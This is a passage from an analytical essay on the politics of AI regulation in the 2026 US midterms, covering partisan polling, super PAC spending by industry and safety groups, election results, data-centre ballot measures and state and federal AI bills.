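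Democrats did somewhat better in Navigator's October poll, in which 32% trusted them on AI and 23% trusted "Trump and Republicans". Their lead may be partly due to Trump's name in the question, since 52% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI, or 67% according to AP-NORC. Even in Navigator's poll, 44% trusted neither side or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration. Trump's unpopularity hasn't yet made voters trust Democrats on AI. Neither party had much reason to act quickly, since so few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

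### Left and right in other countries

AI doesn't seem to divide left and right in every country. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents said whether AI needed regulation, then chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally.

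People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when it favoured safety. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. Across the whole sample, people on the left and right didn't differ in their support for regulation or in the kind they wanted. These views depended much more on how risky and unpredictable people thought AI was.

The pooled result could easily hide a left-right divide in the United States. Americans made up about 14% of the sample, so a ten-point gap between left and right there would produce an overall gap of only 1.4 points if the other countries had none. A divide in Britain or Germany could be hidden in the same way. The survey is evidence against a left-right divide shared across these countries, but it doesn't rule out a divide in any one of them. It also took place nine months before Trump's posts, when American surveys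 were finding little partisan difference in perceived risk too.

Americans do seem divided by party on international AI rules. British and German respondents preferred international regulation, but Americans overall showed no clear preference. In Fox's May poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. These groups nearly cancel out, so the lack of a clear national preference may reflect partisan disagreement rather than indecision. That disagreement is a bigger obstacle to a treaty with China than the ten-point gap over extinction.

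British opinion in September 2026 would be a useful comparison. Going by its headline, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry was growing there that month. British voters heard the same warnings from the same executives, but Trump doesn't lead a British party. If Conservative and Labour voters became more worried at the same rate while Republicans did not, that would be much stronger evidence of Trump's influence than any American poll so far.

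## Campaign money, the 2026 midterms and votes on AI laws

AI companies, their investors and their critics spent more than $70 million on the 2026 congressional elections. The industry's defenders say philanthropists linked to effective altruism paid for the alarm about AI, while safety advocates say the attacks on them were funded by AI investors.

### Who pays for each side

The industry's main super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, a few months before its rival, Public First. The table shows their largest known donors, as Gage and Sledge report them.

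| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the network's nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Main aim | One national law that overrides state laws | Binding rules for the most advanced developers |

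Anthropic's share grew quickly. It was still $20 million in mid-July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) reports that the second $25 million, which Brockman withheld, was due by the end of March 2026. In June Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he felt "terrible" about the distraction the super PAC had caused. The payment was already overdue when Guardrails Alliance launched that month, so employees' objections probably influenced his decision more than the new group did.

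Leading the Future says it has raised over $140 million, but Citation Needed counted only $75.8 million in its three super PACs in July. The larger figure may include pledges, later donations and money held by its nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Another pro-industry group, Innovation Council Action, has ties to All-In, the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

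Sledge notes that Anthropic told Public First's nonprofit not to use its money on elections. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit can pay its staff with Anthropic's money and spend other donors' money on campaigns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups the two networks together. It describes over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, as one small group's attempt to choose who regulates it.

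Foundations linked to effective altruism can't legally pay for campaign advertisements. They fund research, training and policy staff. Open Philanthropy has also funded technical safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told the magazine that the movement's organisations are far from the single machine Sacks describes.

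In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), Foundation for Freedom Online makes a conservative case against the people this money supports. The group says some AI safety experts previously worked on countering disinformation, and it compares their rise to the growth of a "censorship industry". It also attacks METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, because METR's chief executive has supported open borders. The group has a stronger argument when it calls METR Anthropic's favoured evaluator, since a tester that needs a company's permission to see its models has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

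Money has helped both sides reach more people, but that doesn't mean they would hold different views without it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI labs supported slower development, according to Johnston, even though their employers profit from speed. He also found that some of the loudest critics of AI safety had no known connection with the industry.

### Ten thousand posts

Johnston investigated who was behind the attacks on AI safety advocates that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that existing liability laws make regulation unnecessary.

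All nine had existed for a long time and rose sharply after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay on slowing down. The most active accounts belonged largely to an overlapping group with ties to the industry or the government. Johnston names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen's firm, the White House, All-In and Alliance for the Future, an anti-regulation group that doesn't disclose its donors. He also names critics without known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

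Johnston has a stake in the dispute. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025 for information about its funding. He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI and they deserve scepticism too.

His analysis is good evidence that people with money at stake took a large part in the attacks, but weak evidence that they planned them together. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so it isn't surprising that they posted many. The sharp rise could also have happened without planning. For example, if accounts that normally write 100 posts a day about AI, including 20 attacks on safety advocates, wrote 500 a day in the same proportions after a viral resignation, their attacks would rise to 100 a day. A fairer comparison would track attacks as a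 share of everything the accounts wrote, and apply the same searches to people warning about AI. Those searches would probably show Public First and its allies posting heavily in the same week.

Proof of coordination would require payments, shared drafts or identical wording posted minutes apart. Citing reporting by the journalist Taylor Lorenz, Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* says that the super PAC paid for fake accounts that posted calls for violence to discredit its opponents. Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, so its summary needs checking against the payments themselves. Even if the accusation is true, it concerns one network's fake accounts, not the dozens of real people in Johnston's sample.

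### How much the two sides spent

Safety and populist groups outspent the industry's groups by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's count on 6 November. These figures come from a tracker that counts spending for or against candidates by "a curated set of PACs", as Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains. They leave out lobbying and most advertising by nonprofits.

White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million in AI spending by 3 November, $6.7 million more than Gage. Even if the industry's side spent all of the difference, its total would have been $34.6 million, about $10 million less than its opponents' total. Estimates for single races vary proportionally more. Those for AI money behind Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, range from $3.2 million in Gage's official records to $4.8 million in press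 reports.

According to Transformer's later figures, from 1 December, Public First's Democratic and Republican committees spent a combined $26.4 million, so much of the $44.4 million came from other groups. The committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December, could change these totals slightly, but probably not which side spent more.

Most of the money went into primaries. By late October the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on them, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections (Sledge). The primary spending included $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI (Sledge). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan,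 2026).

Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get a friendlier legislator by opposing Bores. State legislators considering an AI bill may still remember his defeat. But they also have the example of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two best-known AI safety bills and won Nancy Pelosi's old House seat with Public First's support.

### Party counted for more than AI money

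Both networks can report high win rates if they count safe seats. CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and two others had not yet had theirs. The crypto industry has used the same method for longer. Its main super PAC network claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

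The table covers the general-election candidates that *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Gage, Curi and White, 2026) names as having support from either side. Some of that support came during the primaries. The table leaves out most safe seats. The industry row includes Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supports Republicans.

| Supported by | Democrats who won | Democrats who lost | Republicans who won | Republicans who lost |
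|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First network | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Industry groups | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Party predicts these results far better than AI money does. Five of the six Democrats won, compared with one of the 13 Republicans. The Democrat who lost, Jimmy Gomez of California, ran against another Democrat. The Republican who won, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, ran against an independent, so no Republican in the table beat a Democrat. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks supported opposing candidates, the industry's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer.

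Republicans lost with support from either side, so these results don't show that Republican voters reject AI safety. Public First's one win in five isn't meaningfully better than the industry's none in eight. Some candidates lost despite unusual advantages. Rhett Marques, for example, lost to a Democrat in an Alabama district that had been redrawn to favour Republicans, after Public First spent $960,000 on his primary.

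Public First's plan to build support in both parties has still suffered a practical setback, because the new Congress will contain few Republicans it helped elect. A Republican who won a safe-seat primary with its help would have survived the wave. That is a good reason to start with those primaries in 2028, provided the candidate doesn't become known mainly for the donors, as Carrick Flynn did in Oregon.

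The networks' ads were often as partisan as any other political ads. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic committee praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA", while another ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters would have learned nothing about AI from either ad, so a win for either candidate doesn't show that voters supported the donors' policy.

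### Eleven wins and ten losers

The populist groups say every candidate they opposed lost, and Gage puts their record at "11 for 11" in his summary. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, but both opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so the 11 losses involve only ten candidates. On the morning after the election, White listed three of the ten races as too close to call. Two days later, Gage counted all three as losses, when a few races across the country were still uncalled.

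Nine of the ten were Republicans. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, including their first in Kansas since 1932, according to *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The Kansas seat had belonged to Roger Marshall, one of Tomorrow Together's targets. The groups also chose mostly vulnerable candidates, since there is little point in attacking someone who can't lose.

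The table shows the probability that all ten targets would lose if the groups' spending had no effect, assuming that the races were independent and every target was equally likely to lose.

| Chance that each target would have lost anyway | Chance that all ten lose |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

At 70%, ten losses would be surprising enough to suggest that the campaigns helped, but at 90% they would happen about one time in three. Nobody can say precisely what the figure is, and small changes in it greatly affect the conclusion.

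Even the 3% is too low, because the races weren't independent. The same unpopular president and economy affected all nine Republicans. Suppose that before the campaign a wave year and an ordinary year were equally likely, and that each target had a 95% chance of losing in a wave year and a 45% chance in an ordinary one. Each target's overall chance of losing is still 70%, but the chance that all ten lose is half of 0.95¹⁰ plus half of 0.45¹⁰, or about 30%. That is about ten times as high as when the races are treated as independent, even if the advertisements had no effect.

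Gomez's loss is the most informative of the ten cases because a Democratic wave can't explain it. He lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, after Guardrails Alliance opposed him. But he was also a sitting congressman facing a challenger from his left in a year when voters were angry, and one race isn't enough to separate the effects of these factors.

Husted's defeat is weaker evidence of the populists' influence than they might like. The crypto industry spent $64 million to help him, its most ever on one race, while Tomorrow Together planned to spend only $2.5 million against him and Marshall together. Since $64 million didn't save Husted, it's unlikely that Tomorrow Together's much smaller campaign defeated him.

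It would be much more convincing to compare the swing against each target with the swing against similar Republicans whom the groups had not targeted. Better still, a group could list 20 vulnerable candidates and advertise against 10 of them, chosen at random.

### How much AI mattered to voters

An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. In The Argument's poll a few months earlier, only 6% of registered voters had put AI among their two most important issues. Some of the gap may reflect a real increase in concern, since AI was in the news all autumn. But the polls also asked different questions, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor but could pick only two as most important.

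Guardrails Alliance's sister organisation has its own poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had taken money from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties for someone who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centres. The group has an interest in these results because it raises money by telling donors the same thing. People also tend to overstate how much an issue would affect their vote when a pollster has just raised it, and in a real campaign many never learn who paid for an advertisement.

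Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) looked for the effect in the election results. It had scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated (87%) were boosters. That figure means little unless we know what share of all House Republicans were boosters. If that share were 85%, for example, boosters and sceptics would have lost at nearly the same rate.

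The parties' average scores were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican leaders' dismissal of AI risk in September therefore hadn't yet produced an equally wide gap in members' records on safety.

### Data centres on the ballot

Republican politicians support data centres much more than people living near the sites do. On the same day, voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a report that describes a ban written into the city charter of Edgewater, Florida, and limits on data centres seeking tax breaks in Perry, Ohio.

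Ordinary majorities in each place can produce a result as lopsided as 40 out of 41. Newsweek cites a Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community. If 70% of voters in every town felt that way, opponents would win all 41 votes. The places that voted also weren't typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where people have organised against a project.

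This is still the clearest electoral success for people who want to restrain AI companies. Voters on local measures decide on a project rather than a party, and Annenberg had found opposition growing among both Republicans and Democrats that summer. But this success puts no limits on the models themselves.

### How legislators voted

Votes on AI safety bills range from nearly unanimous to nearly party-line, sometimes for similar bills in the same year. The table compares votes in state senates and the US Senate. Its last column shows the smallest possible number of Republican yes votes, calculated by subtracting the number of Democratic seats from the total votes in favour.

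| Vote | Result | Republican seats | Republicans in favour, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, May 2024 | 32–1 | 8 | 0 |
| California SB 1047, final version, August 2024 | 30–9 | 9 | 0 |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | 58–1 | 22 | 17 |
| US Senate, removal of the ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | 99–1 | 53 | 52 |
| California SB 53, final version, September 2025 | 29–8 | 10 | 0 |

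SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive AI models write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and face lawsuits if they caused a disaster. Only one senator opposed it in May 2024, when few people outside the industry had heard of it. By August it was famous, technology investors were campaigning against it, and nine senators voted no, which matched the number of Republicans in the Senate. Its author had weakened the bill between the two votes, so the extra opposition can't be a reaction to harsher terms. This roughly fits the theory that causes divide the parties as they grow.

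The bill's most damaging opponents, however, were Democrats. Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress spoke out against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom supported SB 53 because it left out the parts of the earlier bill that companies feared most, but apparently not many Republicans were persuaded by the change.

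New York's RAISE Act had much the same purpose as SB 53, yet at least 17 of the state's 22 Republican senators voted for it. An AI safety bill can therefore win Republican votes even after a famous fight over a similar one elsewhere. The senators risked little by voting yes, because Democrats had enough votes to pass the bill alone. Bipartisan support also didn't stop the industry from aiming its largest attack of the election at Bores, the bill's co-author.

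Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Democrats control both chambers and the governor's office in all three states, so they could pass their AI laws without Republican votes. A bill in Congress would need Republican votes, so the state laws don't show what Congress would do.

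### Preemption

A federal law could override all of these state laws at once, which is why Leading the Future wants one. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes blocking state rules as a central purpose of the industry's spending. Companies reasonably object to following 50 different sets of rules. A national law could solve that problem and still be strict, but the industry has mostly proposed weak federal rules or none.

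The industry came closest to blocking state AI laws with a ten-year ban that passed the House by one vote in May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him. She then abandoned the deal because it left children and musicians unprotected, and proposed removing the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Blackburn's decision mattered more than the final vote count because it ended the last serious attempt to find enough Republican votes.

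That December, Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatening to withhold some of their broadband funding. A president can't cancel state laws by order, so the industry still needs Congress or the courts to override them.

The transpartisan strategy deserves most of the credit for defeating the ban in 2025, because the ban's critics included Republican governors and Trump supporters whom no Democratic campaign could have recruited. The electoral groups helped make another attempt politically riskier. By December 2026, none of the three main federal proposals on advanced AI would override stronger state laws (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). One of them came from Lori Trahan, although her draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte earlier that year would have overridden many state laws.

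Most sponsors of these proposals are Democrats. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator but set no binding safety standards, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. In September 2025, the best-known bill of this kind had one Republican sponsor, Hawley, and one Democratic sponsor, Blumenthal.

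Democrats held 47 Senate seats before the election, counting the independents who vote with them. If they gained seven and lost none, they now have 54. A bill with every Democrat behind it would have needed 13 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster in 2026, and would need six in 2027. Overriding a Trump veto would have required 20 Republican senators before the election and would require 13 now, along with two-thirds of the House. The Democratic gains narrowed these gaps more than any AI group did, but they also removed some of the Republicans whom Public First had hoped to count on.
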